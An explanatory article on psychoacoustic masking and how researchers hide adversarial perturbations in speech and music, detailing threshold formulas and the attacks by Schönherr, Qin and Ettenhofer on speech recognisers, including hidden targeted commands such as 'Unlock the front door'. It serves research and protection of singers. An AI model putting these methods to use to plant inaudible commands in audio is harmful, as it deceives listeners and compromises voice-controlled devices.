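# Psychoacoustic masking in adversarial audio, and how accompaniment hides perturbations in music

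## What is an adversarial perturbation in audio, and what is masking?

An adversarial perturbation in audio is a signal added to a recording so that a machine-learning model misinterprets it, while listeners notice nothing. For example, singing voice conversion (SVC) software learns a singer's voice from a few recordings and then makes someone else's performance sound like that singer. One virtual imitation of the Mandopop star Stefanie Sun has covered more than 1,000 songs this way, far more than she released in a 23-year career. To prevent such covers, a record company could add a faint, carefully computed signal to a singer's vocals before releasing a track. Fans should hear the same song, but SVC software given the file should produce a voice that is not the singer's, or lyrics that nobody can make out. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system that does this in *SongBsAb*.

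Whether fans hear the same song depends on human hearing, and the main way to predict it is through masking, in which a loud sound can make a fainter one inaudible. Engineers have measured this effect for decades, mostly to compress music.

### Sound as numbers

A digital recording is a waveform, a list of numbers (samples) that trace the air pressure at the microphone over time. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked a speech recogniser that takes 16,000 samples per second, each a whole number between about −32,000 and 32,000.

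Ears sort sound by frequency, and the frequencies in speech and music change constantly. Programs therefore use the short-time Fourier transform, which cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames and splits each one into pure tones. Each frame becomes a row of frequency bins, each covering a narrow range of frequencies. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, use frames of 2,048 samples and start a new one every 512 samples. At 16,000 samples per second, a frame lasts 128 milliseconds and a bin is about 8 Hz wide. The power spectral density gives the power in each bin.

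Sound powers span a very wide range, so engineers compare them in decibels (dB), a logarithmic unit. The difference in decibels between powers P₁ and P₂ is 10 log₁₀(P₁/P₂), so a sound 10 dB higher has ten times the power, and one 30 dB lower has a thousandth of it. Engineers measure absolute levels in dB SPL (sound pressure level), where 0 is near the faintest sound a person can hear and pain begins at around 140. A sound file has no SPL of its own because the listener controls the volume, so any model of what a listener will hear has to assume a playback level.

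### The adversarial problem

Call the original recording x and the perturbation δ. The altered recording is

x′ = x + δ

and the aim is for a model f to give a wrong output on x′ although x′ sounds like x. In an attack on speech recognition, f turns audio into text. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *DOMPTEUR*, give the example of a recording of "Play the Beatles" that the recogniser transcribes as "Unlock the front door". This is a targeted attack, since the attacker chose the wrong output in advance. Untargeted attacks, which accept any error, are easier and mostly pointless against speech recognisers. As Carlini and Wagner remark, an adversary gains little from a misspelled word.

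To find δ, the attacker starts with δ = 0 and defines a loss ℓ, a number that shrinks as the model's output approaches the chosen text y. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to adjust each sample. After thousands of small adjustments, the model usually outputs y. This version of the attack is called white-box because it requires full access to the model's parameters.

Without some limit on δ the problem is trivial, because the attacker could simply replace the recording with someone speaking the command. The usual limit comes from research on images:

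minimise ℓ(f(x + δ), y) subject to max |δᵢ| < ε

Here δᵢ is the change to sample i, and ε caps the max-norm of δ, which is the largest change to any single sample.

A protective perturbation uses the same algebra, but the rights holder or speaker adds δ and the adversary runs the model. The model also differs. In the singer's case, f may be an identity encoder, the part of an SVC system that turns a recording into a list of numbers describing whose voice it is, and δ moves those numbers away from the singer's own. δ can also disturb the component that encodes the lyrics.

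An attacker can tailor δ to one known recogniser and may need it to work only once. A record company, by contrast, releases one file to everybody, without knowing which software a copyist will run or whether the copyist wants the singer's voice or the song's words and melody. Its audience is also more demanding, because people play songs for pleasure, often many times, whereas a voice command only has to avoid arousing suspicion. Chen and colleagues argue that, for this reason, protection for songs must meet a higher standard of quality than protection for speech.

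### What the ear misses

The threshold in quiet is the level at which an average listener can just detect a pure tone when nothing else is sounding, roughly the level of a wristwatch ticking across a silent bedroom. It depends heavily on frequency. The standard formula, which Qin and colleagues use, puts it at about 23 dB SPL at 100 Hz, −5 dB near 3,300 Hz and 66 dB at 16,000 Hz. A perturbation around 3,000 Hz must therefore be very faint to go unheard, while one at the very top of the spectrum can be fairly strong.

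These figures are averages, and they don't mark a sharp limit. The handbook chapter *Psychoacoustics* describes the chance of detecting a sound as rising gradually with its level, so experimenters choose a point on that slope as the threshold, such as 75% correct answers when guessing would give 50%. A person with normal hearing may also be as much as 20 dB more or less sensitive than the mean at a given frequency. When papers in this literature call a sound "inaudible", they nearly always mean that an average listener is predicted not to hear it.

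Other sounds raise the level a sound must reach to be heard. In simultaneous masking, a louder sound (the masker) hides a fainter one (the maskee) that occurs at the same time. HyperPhysics' *Masking* gives the example of someone at a running tap who cannot hear a person talking across the room. The masking threshold, written θ, is the level at each time and frequency below which an added sound should go unheard.

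How much a masker hides depends on whether it is noise or a tone. *Perceptual Coding of Digital Audio*, a 2000 review by Painter and Spanias, describes two measurements with maskers at 80 dB SPL. A narrow band of noise around 410 Hz hid a tone of the same frequency at up to 76 dB. A pure tone at 1,000 Hz hid a narrow band of noise around that frequency only up to 56 dB, which is 20 dB lower. A recording made up entirely of clean, steady tones may therefore hide less than its loudness suggests.

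A loud sound can also mask sounds that come shortly before or after it. In forward masking, the masker hides a later sound, as when a slamming door makes a clock tick inaudible a twentieth of a second later. Painter and Spanias report that this effect lasts 50 to 300 milliseconds, depending on the masker's strength and duration. Eisenhofer and colleagues attribute it to the time the auditory system needs to recover from a loud sound. In backward masking, the masker hides a sound that came just before it, such as the scrape of a drumstick right before it lands. This can happen because the ear and brain take time to process sound, so a loud event can interfere with a faint one that arrived slightly earlier. Backward masking is much weaker and is significant for only about 1 to 2 milliseconds, so a drum hit does essentially nothing to hide a perturbation that begins 20 milliseconds before it.

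Qin and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both build their limits on simultaneous masking alone.

### Critical bands

A masker works best on sounds close to it in frequency because of how the ear separates frequencies. Sound sets up waves along the basilar membrane, a strip of tissue inside the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear. Each frequency peaks at a different place on the membrane, so the ear behaves like a row of overlapping filters, each passing a limited range of frequencies. Only sound that passes through the same filter as a faint tone does much to hide it.

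The width of such a filter is a critical band. One way to measure it is to place a faint noise between two louder tones and slowly move the tones apart. The listener's threshold for the noise stays the same until the tones are more than a critical band apart, then drops quickly, making the noise easier to hear. Painter and Spanias give a width of about 100 Hz for bands centred below 500 Hz, and roughly 20% of the centre frequency above that.

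Hertz are an awkward unit for masking because the same distance in hertz covers a different share of a critical band at different frequencies. The Bark scale measures frequency in critical bands instead. One Bark is one band, and about 24 of them cover the main range of hearing. The step from 1,000 to 1,100 Hz is about 0.6 Bark, but the step from 4,000 to 4,100 Hz is only 0.14, so two sounds 100 Hz apart are far more likely to interfere near 4,000 Hz.

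Masking spreads unevenly into neighbouring bands. In the simple model that Painter and Spanias describe, masking falls by about 25 dB per Bark towards lower frequencies but only about 10 dB per Bark towards higher ones, so a bass note masks higher sounds more than a high note masks lower ones.

### Why amplitude and power are poor guides

We can use these figures to test the max-norm limit. Suppose a sustained note has one strong partial (a single pure-tone component of a musical sound) at 1,000 Hz and 80 dB SPL, and nothing around 4,000 Hz. Two perturbations are identical narrow bands of noise at 50 dB SPL, except that one surrounds the partial at 1,000 Hz and the other is at 4,000 Hz.

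| | Noise around 1,000 Hz | Noise around 4,000 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the noise | 50 dB SPL | 50 dB SPL |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 30 dB | 30 dB |
| Approximate threshold | 56 dB SPL | −3 dB SPL |
| Noise relative to threshold | 6 dB below | 53 dB above |

The first threshold was measured for noise under an 80 dB tone. The second is the threshold in quiet, because 4,000 Hz is almost 9 Bark above the partial, and the partial's masking effect, which falls by 10 dB per Bark, disappears well before that point. The threshold in quiet strictly applies to pure tones, but the 53 dB margin is much larger than any difference this makes. A listener should not hear the first noise, but the second would be about as loud as a quiet conversation.

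But they have the same total power and the same signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the power of the recording divided by the power of the perturbation. Their peak amplitudes are also nearly the same, because moving a band of noise up in frequency barely changes its peaks. So no limit on power or sample amplitude can distinguish between them.

JJ Johnston and Karlheinz Brandenburg, two pioneers of audio compression, demonstrated the same point with music. Slaney (2025) put their sound files back online in *13dB Miracle*. In every version, the noise has one-twentieth of the music's power, an SNR of 13 dB, but the versions sound very different depending on where the noise lies in time and frequency.

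The max-norm is worse than uninformative, because the search for δ tends to produce changes as large as the limit allows. Qin and colleagues note that the limit leads to a small amount of perturbation spread evenly through the whole recording. This includes the pauses between words, where the masking threshold falls to the threshold in quiet but ε stays the same. In loud passages, the same ε rules out changes that nobody would hear.

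Carlini and Wagner measured distortion as the peak of δ relative to the peak of x. Their perturbations averaged −31 dB, so the largest change was about 1/35 of the largest sample. They compared this to the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room, but people can hear that noise when nobody is talking. The two peaks can also occur at different moments, so a shout at the start of a clip makes noise in the silence at its end measure as quieter. Carlini and Wagner conceded that the measure might be imperfect, but expected a small enough perturbation to be imperceptible. Qin and colleagues, Carlini among them, later reported that people could hear these perturbations. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, had already objected that the constraint came from work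 on images and did not account for hearing.

### Where the masking models came from

Both groups took their hearing thresholds from earlier work on audio. *Transform coding of audio signals using perceptual noise criteria* (1988) describes a Bell Labs coder that used a masking threshold to decide how coarsely to store each part of the spectrum. Coarse storage adds noise, and the coder kept that noise under the threshold. In a formal test, listeners could not tell its output at 128 kilobits per second from the original. MP3 works on the same principle, and Schönherr and colleagues took their thresholds from MP3 compression. Qin and colleagues took theirs from a textbook on audio watermarking, the practice of hiding an inaudible identifying mark in a recording.

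Adversarial perturbations are harder for the borrowed hearing models to handle than compression noise, which is a by-product that nobody shapes to deceive a neural network. An adversarial perturbation comes from a search that moves energy to wherever it changes the network's output at the least penalty, including any time and frequency at which the hearing model sets its threshold too high.

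## How is a masking threshold computed from a recording?

To compute a masking threshold, a program splits a recording into short frames, finds the strongest components in each frame, estimates how much sound each one hides at nearby frequencies, and adds up the results. MPEG, the standards group behind MP3, published two procedures of this kind for audio coders. Qin and colleagues use a simplified version of the first, and their appendix gives every constant needed to repeat the calculation.

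### From samples to an assumed loudness

For each frame of N = 2,048 samples, the Fourier transform gives a value s(k) for every frequency bin k. The power in that bin, in decibels, is

P(k) = 10 log₁₀ |s(k)/N|²

To assume a playback level, Qin and colleagues shift the whole spectrum until its highest value stands at 96 dB SPL:

P̄(k) = 96 − max P + P(k)

The recording's spectrum is shifted so that its peak counts as 96 dB SPL, and a bin 36 dB below the peak counts as 60 dB SPL. The perturbation's spectrum is shifted by the same amount, so a perturbation 50 dB fainter than the recording stays 50 dB fainter.

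The maximum should come from the whole recording. The printed formula takes it over the bins of a single frame, which would raise every pause between words to 96 dB and treat the faint hiss there as a loud masker. Schönherr and colleagues set the loudest point in the recording to 95 dB and use it as their reference level, so quiet passages stay quiet.

### Choosing the maskers

A bin counts as a masker if it is at least as strong as the bins on either side, reaches the threshold in quiet, and is the strongest within 0.5 Bark. The last condition keeps one broad peak from counting as several maskers.

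A pure tone never lands in one bin alone, because cutting the sound into frames smears it over the neighbours. The program therefore adds the power of the two adjacent bins to that of the peak:

L = 10 log₁₀ [10^(P̄(k−1)/10) + 10^(P̄(k)/10) + 10^(P̄(k+1)/10)]

L is the masker's level. The program also needs the masker's position on the Bark scale, which it gets from the frequency f in hertz:

b(f) = 13 arctan(0.00076 f) + 3.5 arctan[(f/7500)²]

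MPEG's original procedure also separates tonal maskers from noise maskers. It classes a peak as a tone if it is at least 7 dB above its surroundings, then combines the remaining power in each critical band into a single noise masker. Noise hides more than a tone of the same level, so the procedure uses a different formula for each. Qin and colleagues skip this step and treat every masker as a tone, which they regard as the cautious choice. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, restore the distinction. They compared their attack with one that limits the perturbation's overall size, not with an all-tonal version, so their results don't show how much the distinction helps.

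Treating everything as a tone is cautious for noisy sounds, such as a cymbal crash or the consonant "s", because the simplified method counts the power of only three bins for each masker. A critical band around 1,000 Hz holds about 20.

### One masker, then two

Each masker produces its own threshold curve, which is highest at the masker's frequency and falls away on both sides. Let d be the distance in Bark from the masker, positive towards higher frequencies. The curve is

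T(d) = L − 6.025 − 0.275 b + S(d)

where b is the masker's position in Bark. The first three terms set the height of the peak. S(d) is the spreading function, which describes how masking weakens with distance, and here it consists of two straight lines:

S(d) = 27 d, for d ≤ 0

S(d) = [−27 + 0.37 max(L − 40, 0)] d, for d > 0

At frequencies below the masker, the curve always drops by 27 dB per Bark. At frequencies above it, the curve drops less steeply as the masker gets louder, because loud sounds excite a wider stretch of the basilar membrane on the high-frequency side.

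A 60 dB masker at 1,000 Hz lies at 8.51 Bark, so the offset is 6.025 + 0.275 × 8.51, or about 8.4 dB, and the threshold at the masker's frequency is 51.6 dB. One Bark below the masker, at about 850 Hz, the threshold is 27 dB lower, at 24.6 dB. Above the masker, the slope is −27 + 0.37 × 20 = −19.6 dB per Bark, so the threshold one Bark up, at about 1,170 Hz, is 32.0 dB.

The last step combines the curves from all maskers with the threshold in quiet, written here as Q:

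θ(k) = 10 log₁₀ [10^(Q(k)/10) + Σ 10^(Tⱼ(k)/10)]

The sum runs over the maskers j. The formula adds powers, not decibels, so the largest term is usually close to the total. At 850 Hz the threshold in quiet is about 4 dB, and adding it to the masker's 24.6 dB gives 24.7 dB. The masker's own curve falls below the threshold in quiet at about 750 Hz and 1,470 Hz, so a single 60 dB tone hides almost nothing outside that range.

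A second 60 dB masker at about 1,350 Hz, two Bark above the first, has a slightly larger offset of 8.9 dB because the offset grows with frequency.

| Frequency | Threshold with the first masker only | Threshold with both maskers |
|---|---|---|
| 850 Hz | 24.7 dB | 24.7 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 51.6 dB | 51.6 dB |
| 1,170 Hz | 32.0 dB | 32.7 dB |
| 1,350 Hz | 12.8 dB | 51.1 dB |

The second masker raises the threshold by 38 dB at its own frequency, by less than 1 dB halfway between the two maskers, and not at all at 1,000 Hz. Even where two maskers contribute equally, their sum is only 3 dB higher than either contribution alone. An added sound therefore adds most of its masking in parts of the spectrum that were nearly empty.

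### Thresholds from an MP3 encoder

The MP3 thresholds that Schönherr and colleagues use are based on listening experiments by the psychoacoustician Eberhard Zwicker. An MP3 encoder splits the recording into granules of 576 samples, each lasting 36 milliseconds at 16,000 samples per second. It groups the spectrum into scale-factor bands, which are ranges of frequencies that it encodes with the same coarseness. It then measures the energy in each band and uses it to set the band's threshold.

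The resulting threshold has one value for each band and granule. Qin and colleagues' curve has a sharp peak at each masker and, in the 60 dB example, falls by 10 to 14 dB within half a Bark. A single tone therefore raises the threshold equally across its whole scale-factor band in the first method, but mainly near its own frequency in Qin and colleagues' method.

MP3 encoders also treat tones differently from noise. *Psychoacoustic Models for Perceptual Audio Coding* (Herre and Dick, 2019) explains that MPEG's second procedure, intended mainly for MP3, tries to predict the strength and phase of each frequency bin from the preceding blocks. A steady tone is easy to predict, unlike noise, so the encoder can measure how tonal a band is and set a lower threshold where tones dominate. It therefore assumes that a held flute note masks less than a hiss of the same power, whereas Qin and colleagues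 apply one formula to both.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

Herre and Dick point out that an imperfect psychoacoustic model can still work well for audio compression, and that the common models capture only a small part of what researchers know about hearing. The models' errors can make the estimated masking threshold too high or too low.

The playback level is a guess, and assuming loud playback makes the threshold too high at frequencies above a masker whenever people listen more quietly. Suppose the strongest partial of a sung note lies at 1,000 Hz and sets the peak of the recording, so that the program treats it as 96 dB SPL. At that level the upper slope is only 6.3 dB per Bark. If a listener hears the partial at 70 dB SPL, the same formula gives a slope of 15.9 dB per Bark. Three Bark above the partial, at about 1,570 Hz, the program allows a perturbation 27 dB below the partial,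 but at the listener's volume the partial hides only sounds at least 56 dB below it. Unless something else covers that region, a perturbation at the allowed level is 29 dB above the threshold for that listener.

For sounds that only the threshold in quiet hides, the error is in the opposite direction. Turning the volume down pushes them further below the threshold, and turning it up can make them audible, though this should be rare because 96 dB is already very loud. Equipment can also cause errors. For example, a small loudspeaker that reproduces little bass may remove a masker but still play the higher-frequency perturbation it was hiding. Herre and Dick report that designers of audio coders often avoid fully exploiting the threshold in quiet and the spread of masking between bands, because they can't know how people will play the file.

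The model is also based on an idealised listener. Its formula for the threshold in quiet fits a young person with acute hearing, so it is conservative for many older listeners. The masking curves are averages with no such margin, so a listener with sharper hearing will notice sounds that are hidden according to the model. Training also matters, and measurements of backward masking depend strongly on how well trained the subjects are. A song that reaches a million people will reach many listeners with sharp or trained hearing, and the curves will underestimate how much they can hear.

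Researchers measured masking mostly with one tone or one narrow band of noise at a time, and turning those results into a formula for music leaves a lot of room for choice. *TONE-MASKING NOISE*, a lecture page, combines the same offset with a rounder spreading function. Herre and Dick describe a simplified coder model, designed to save computation, that sets the threshold 29 dB below the energy in each band for every kind of sound and lets it fall by 30 dB per Bark downwards and 15 dB upwards. For the 60 dB masker at 1,000 Hz, the three give these individual thresholds, before adding the threshold in quiet:

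| Model | One Bark below | At the masker | One Bark above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 24.6 dB | 51.6 dB | 32.0 dB |
| *TONE-MASKING NOISE* | 43.7 dB | 51.6 dB | 47.3 dB |
| Simplified coder model in Herre and Dick | 1 dB | 31 dB | 16 dB |

The coder model uses the energy of whole bands, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but gaps of 20 dB or more are far too large for that alone to explain. Qin and colleagues assume that masking spreads less than the lecture page gives, but they assume more masking at the masker's own frequency.

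That generosity matters because perturbations tend to resemble noise more than pure tones. According to Herre and Dick, noise can hide a tone that is about 6 dB fainter, but a tone can hide noise only if the noise is about 20 dB fainter. Qin and colleagues' offset of 8.4 dB at 1,000 Hz is much closer to the first figure, although they call all their maskers tonal. The lecture page uses the same offset for noise that masks a tone. In the experiment described earlier, an 80 dB tone at 1,000 Hz hid noise only up to 56 dB, but Qin and colleagues' formula puts the threshold for that masker at 71.6 dB, almost 16 dB too high. Noisy maskers don't necessarily solve the problem either, since one study of wide-band noise found that noise had to be nearly 26 dB weaker than the noise covering it. So treating every masker as a tone is cautious compared with MPEG's formula for noise maskers, but it doesn't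 guarantee that a noisy perturbation will go unheard.

The error grows when a perturbation sits just under the threshold in many bins at once. Both groups compare the perturbation with the threshold one bin at a time, but the ear responds to all the energy that passes through a critical band. In the example of the 60 dB masker at 1,000 Hz, a noise could exactly reach the threshold in each of the 20 or so bins within half a Bark of the masker. No bin would exceed its limit, but the noise in those bins would add up to about 60 dB, which is as strong as the masker. By Herre and Dick's figure, a 60 dB tone hides only about 40 dB of noise. This is a worst case, because a real perturbation rarely fills every bin to the limit, but an optimiser is likely to move towards it when the attack needs a larger perturbation. In MPEG's first procedure, the coder reduces the threshold to one signal-to-mask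 ratio for each of 32 sub-bands, so it works with whole bands rather than single bins.

A better model would add up the evidence a listener gets across frequencies. *A Perceptual Model for Sinusoidal Audio Coding Based on Spectral Integration* (van de Par, Kohlrausch and Heusdens, 2005) describes one for a type of coder that stores sound as a set of pure tones. The model accounts for several of the ear's filters contributing to the detection of one added component, and it doesn't need to divide maskers into tones and noise. Listeners clearly preferred its results, and the coder needed over 20% fewer tones to reach a given quality. The tests used coding errors, not perturbations optimised to fool a network, but they suggest that judging each frequency separately misses something people hear.

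Leaving out temporal masking is mostly harmless. Without forward masking, the calculated threshold is too strict just after a loud sound ends. It is also too strict just after a masker starts, when a brief faint sound can be up to 10 dB harder to detect than it would be later.

The long frames cause the opposite error before a sudden loud sound. The program computes one threshold for each 128-millisecond frame, so a drum hit in the second half also raises the threshold for the quiet first half. Backward masking is far too brief to cover that whole half. Overlap between frames helps, because a new frame starts every 32 milliseconds and some frames contain the quiet stretch without the drum. But each frame gives less weight to sound near its edges, so these frames only weakly constrain the perturbation in the last few milliseconds before the hit.

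Audio engineers call the resulting fault pre-echo, a faint noise heard just before a drum hit or a handclap. Herre and Dick describe how coders can reduce it by limiting how fast the threshold may rise from one frame to the next, or by switching to shorter frames when a sudden sound arrives. Qin and colleagues' procedure includes neither remedy. Speech has fewer abrupt, isolated onsets than percussion, so this weakness should matter more in music.

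In a stereo recording, a perturbation computed separately for each channel can stay under both masking thresholds and still be audible, because people separate sounds partly by where they seem to come from. If a singer is in the centre and independent noise comes from the left and right, the listener can hear the noise more easily than the single-channel threshold predicts. Audio coders sometimes process the two channels jointly to keep the noise in the same apparent place as the music.

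A recording with 16,000 samples per second contains no frequencies above 8,000 Hz, or about 21.3 Bark. For speech in that format, the threshold covers the full range the listener hears. A commercial song usually has 44,100 samples per second and reaches beyond 20,000 Hz. If a program computes the threshold from a copy reduced to 16,000 samples per second and adds the perturbation to the full song, it ignores any masking from frequencies above 8,000 Hz. This omission is small, because sounds mask lower frequencies poorly, and it errs towards a quieter perturbation. Releasing the reduced copy would be worse, because the song would lose everything above 8,000 Hz and a threshold computed from the copy would not reflect that loss.

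Running the calculation on the full-rate song avoids that loss but changes the time and frequency resolution. The same 2,048 samples now last only 46 milliseconds, which reduces pre-echo. However, each frequency bin widens from about 8 to 21.5 Hz. A 100 Hz critical band in the bass then contains only four or five bins, so the program may be unable to separate neighboring maskers there.

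## How does the threshold constrain the perturbation?

The search for δ needs a way to limit the perturbation according to the masking threshold. Schönherr and colleagues slow the search where the perturbation is already close to the threshold. Qin and colleagues penalise the perturbation wherever it exceeds the threshold. A newer method, from research on speech denoisers, cuts the perturbation back after every step. None of these methods guarantees that a listener won't hear the perturbation.

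### Scaling the gradient

Schönherr and colleagues attacked Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser that computes the spectrum of each frame, takes the logarithm of its power and passes the result to a neural network. All of these steps are differentiable, so a program can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the spectrum, and then with respect to the samples. The program applies the threshold to the gradient at the spectrum, which has a separate value for each frame t and frequency bin k.

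It first measures the level of the perturbation. If S is the spectrum of the original recording and M is the spectrum of the altered one, the level in each bin is

D(t,k) = 20 log₁₀ (|S(t,k) − M(t,k)| / max |S|)

where the maximum is taken over the whole recording. With D and the threshold θ on the same decibel scale, the room left in the bin is

Φ(t,k) = θ(t,k) − D(t,k)

Φ is positive while the perturbation is below the threshold and negative once it is above. Because the thresholds are tight, the program adds a tolerance λ, in decibels, and sets any negative result to zero:

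Φ*(t,k) = max(Φ(t,k) + λ, 0)

It then rescales Φ* so that the smallest value in the recording becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, which gives a factor Φ̂ for each bin. A second factor, θ̂, is the threshold rescaled in the same way. The program multiplies the gradient by both:

∇X*(t,k) = ∇X(t,k) · Φ̂(t,k) · θ̂(t,k)

Suppose λ is 20 dB, Φ* ranges from 0 to 80 dB, and three bins each have a threshold of 50 dB. In the first bin the perturbation is at 30 dB, so Φ* is 40 dB and Φ̂ is 0.5. In the second it is at 65 dB, which is 15 dB over the threshold but within the tolerance λ, so Φ* is 5 dB, Φ̂ is about 0.06, and the bin can still change slowly. In the third it is at 75 dB, which exceeds the threshold by more than λ, so Φ̂ is zero and the program stops changing the bin. The other factor, θ̂, stays fixed throughout the search and slows changes wherever the threshold is low. Schönherr and colleagues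 added it because Φ̂ alone did not limit the perturbation enough where only very small changes were acceptable.

A tolerance of 20 dB lets the perturbation have 100 times the power that the threshold allows. But even with λ at zero, some bins can end up above the threshold, because the two factors control how fast a bin changes but don't cap its level. One large step can carry a bin past its limit, and a gradient of zero then leaves it there. A bin with a factor of zero can also keep growing when its neighbours do, because the program changes samples, each of which belongs to several overlapping frames, and a change in one frequency bin spills into the bins beside it.

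### What the thresholds cost the attack

Schönherr and colleagues tested the method on 70 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, read aloud by 10 speakers, and ran the search for 500 steps on each sentence. They compared Kaldi's output with the attacker's chosen text using the word error rate, which is the number of deleted, inserted and substituted words divided by the number of words in the chosen text. A fully successful attack scores 0%. The rate can exceed 100% because Kaldi may also output words from the original sentence.

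They also computed the mean audible excess, φ, which is the total decibels by which the perturbation exceeds the threshold, divided by the number of bins.

| Version of the attack | Word error rate | φ |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 1.43% | 11.62 dB |
| Thresholds, λ = 20 dB | 64.29% | 7.04 dB |
| Thresholds, λ = 20 dB, better time alignment | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |

The thresholds made the perturbation less audible by this measure, but the attack then failed on most of the words. Timing was part of the problem, because the first two versions divided the recording evenly among the speech sounds of the target text, regardless of what the speaker was saying at each moment. The third used forced alignment, a standard tool for finding the timing that best fits a text to a recording. A target sound requires a smaller change where the recording already resembles it, which would explain why both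 measures improved.

The paper's definition of φ contradicts its formula for Φ. In the formula, a positive Φ is unused room below the threshold, but the paper treats positive values as excess and averages only those to get φ. The published φ is highest when the program ignores the thresholds altogether, whereas unused room would be highest for the quietest perturbations. The figures therefore make sense only with the sign reversed, as the average of max(D − θ, 0).

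This average also includes the bins with no excess, so it understates how far the others exceed the threshold. If only a quarter of the bins exceeded it, a φ of 5.49 dB would mean an average excess of about 22 dB in those bins.

With forced alignment and 500 steps, changing the tolerance had these effects on speech:

| λ | Word error rate | φ |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 2.14% | 10.11 dB |
| 50 dB | 6.96% | 6.67 dB |
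| 40 dB | 11.07% | 6.53 dB |
| 30 dB | 16.43% | 5.88 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.69% | 4.70 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.21% | 3.05 dB |

A tolerance of 50 dB forbids very little, but φ still fell by 3.4 dB, almost half of the total reduction, while the word error rate rose by less than 5 percentage points. The likely reason is that the two factors steer the perturbation towards bins with high thresholds even when they block almost nothing. Stricter settings were a much worse bargain. Going from 50 to 20 dB lowered φ by only another 1.2 dB and made the word error rate five times higher. And at λ = 0 the perturbation still exceeded the threshold by an average of 3 dB per bin. (For music, φ was lower at every setting.)

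A longer search can make up for a strict threshold, but it adds noise. At λ = 30 dB, doubling the number of steps to 1,000 reduced the word error rate from 16.43% to 7.50% and raised φ from 5.88 to 6.85 dB. In another test, Schönherr and colleagues ran each search until Kaldi produced exactly the target text or the search reached 5,000 steps. At most 9 of the 100 attempts failed in any condition, including λ = 0. So strict thresholds mostly slowed the attack and only occasionally prevented it.

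Kaldi's 2018 configuration is now outdated, and Schönherr and colleagues had full access to it and fed it the files directly. The figures are useful for showing the shape of the trade-off, but they don't predict how a current recogniser would respond.

### Penalising the excess

Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a 2019 recogniser that used a single neural network to turn audio into text. Instead of changing the gradient by hand, they added audibility to the loss:

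ℓ(x, δ, y) = ℓ_net(f(x + δ), y) + α · ℓ_θ(x, δ)

The first term is the ordinary attack loss. The second is a hinge penalty, and α determines how much it counts. For a frame of N samples, the penalty is

ℓ_θ(x, δ) = [1 / (⌊N/2⌋ + 1)] · Σ max{P̄_δ(k) − θ(k), 0}

where P̄_δ(k) is the level of the perturbation in bin k, and the sum runs from k = 0 to ⌊N/2⌋. With N = 2,048 there are 1,025 bins. A bin that is 5 dB above the threshold adds 5/1,025 to the penalty. A bin below the threshold adds nothing, whether it is 1 dB below or 40.

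Minimising both terms from the start was difficult because a large perturbation may fool the network but is hard to push below the threshold without undoing the attack. Qin and colleagues therefore split the search into two stages.

In the first stage, α is zero and the max-norm limit ε keeps the perturbation small. The limit starts at 2,000, on a scale where the largest possible sample is about 32,000. Every ten steps, the program checks the transcript and lowers ε by at least 20% if it matches the target. After 1,000 steps, the result is a small perturbation that produces the target transcript, much like one of Carlini and Wagner's.

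The second stage starts from that perturbation, removes ε and minimises the full loss for 4,000 steps. α starts at 0.05, rises by 20% every 20 steps if the attack still works, and falls by 20% every 50 steps if the attack has stopped working. Without ε, the perturbation can grow in loud passages, while the penalty reduces it where the audio masks it less.

Qin and colleagues tested this attack on 1,000 audiobook recordings, each with a different target sentence of about the same length as the original. Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 target sentences perfectly, but only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings.

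This 100% success rate isn't directly comparable with Schönherr and colleagues' much weaker results, because the two attacks targeted different recognisers and handled conflicts between masking and attack success differently. Whenever Qin and colleagues' attack stopped working, the program relaxed the masking penalty until it worked again. If the masking constraint made the attack harder, the effect would therefore appear as audible perturbation left above the threshold, which the success rate doesn't measure.

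The penalty is also an average, so it can stay low when the excess is concentrated in a few bins. One bin 41 dB above the threshold gives the same penalty as an excess of 0.04 dB in every bin of the frame, though a listener would probably notice only the first.

In practice, the program used a different version of the formula. The logarithms made the optimisation unstable, so Qin and colleagues removed them and compared powers instead of decibels. Their appendix presents this as a technical fix, but it changes which kinds of excess the search will reduce. Take two bins where the perturbation is 10 dB too strong, one in a loud passage with a threshold of 60 dB and the other in a pause with a threshold of 20 dB:

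| | Loud passage | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 60 dB | 20 dB |
| Perturbation | 70 dB | 30 dB |
| Excess in decibels | 10 | 10 |
| Excess in power units | 10⁷ − 10⁶ = 9,000,000 | 10³ − 10² = 900 |

In the hearing model, both bins are equally far above the threshold, but the penalty for the excess in the loud passage is 10,000 times as large. The search is therefore much more likely to leave a faint hiss in the pauses, where there is nothing else to hear.

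Even when the penalty is zero, many bins can sit just under the threshold and add up to an audible sound, because reducing them further does not lower the penalty.

### Optimising everything at once

Ettenhofer and colleagues replaced the two stages with a single loop. Leaving out the terms that simulate a room, they solve

minimise ℓ(f(x + δ), y) + α · β · p(δ)

with a cap on the size of δ. Here p(δ) is the mean of the perturbation's values above the masking threshold. β corrects for the length of the recording, so that the same α can suit short and long clips. The penalty counts from the first step, and α starts low enough for the attack to succeed on any recording. The program then multiplies α by 1.1 after 15 successful steps in a row and lowers it after 100 failures in a row.

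They tried to make a recogniser transcribe 50 recordings as each of four sentences. The masked attack succeeded in 95.5% of cases, compared with 94.5% for a baseline that limited the perturbation's overall size. Masking therefore had no visible cost in success rate. It did result in a much larger perturbation, with an average SNR of 7.1 dB against the baseline's 22.7 dB. Relative to the recording, the masked perturbation had about 37 times as much power, although listeners gave it the better quality ranking. (The paper's abstract says that masking improved the SNR, but its own results show the opposite.)

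This is good evidence that a perturbation's position in the spectrum can matter more than its power. The evidence for the single loop is weaker, because Ettenhofer and colleagues did not test a two-stage version of the same attack.

### Why playback through a room needs a larger perturbation

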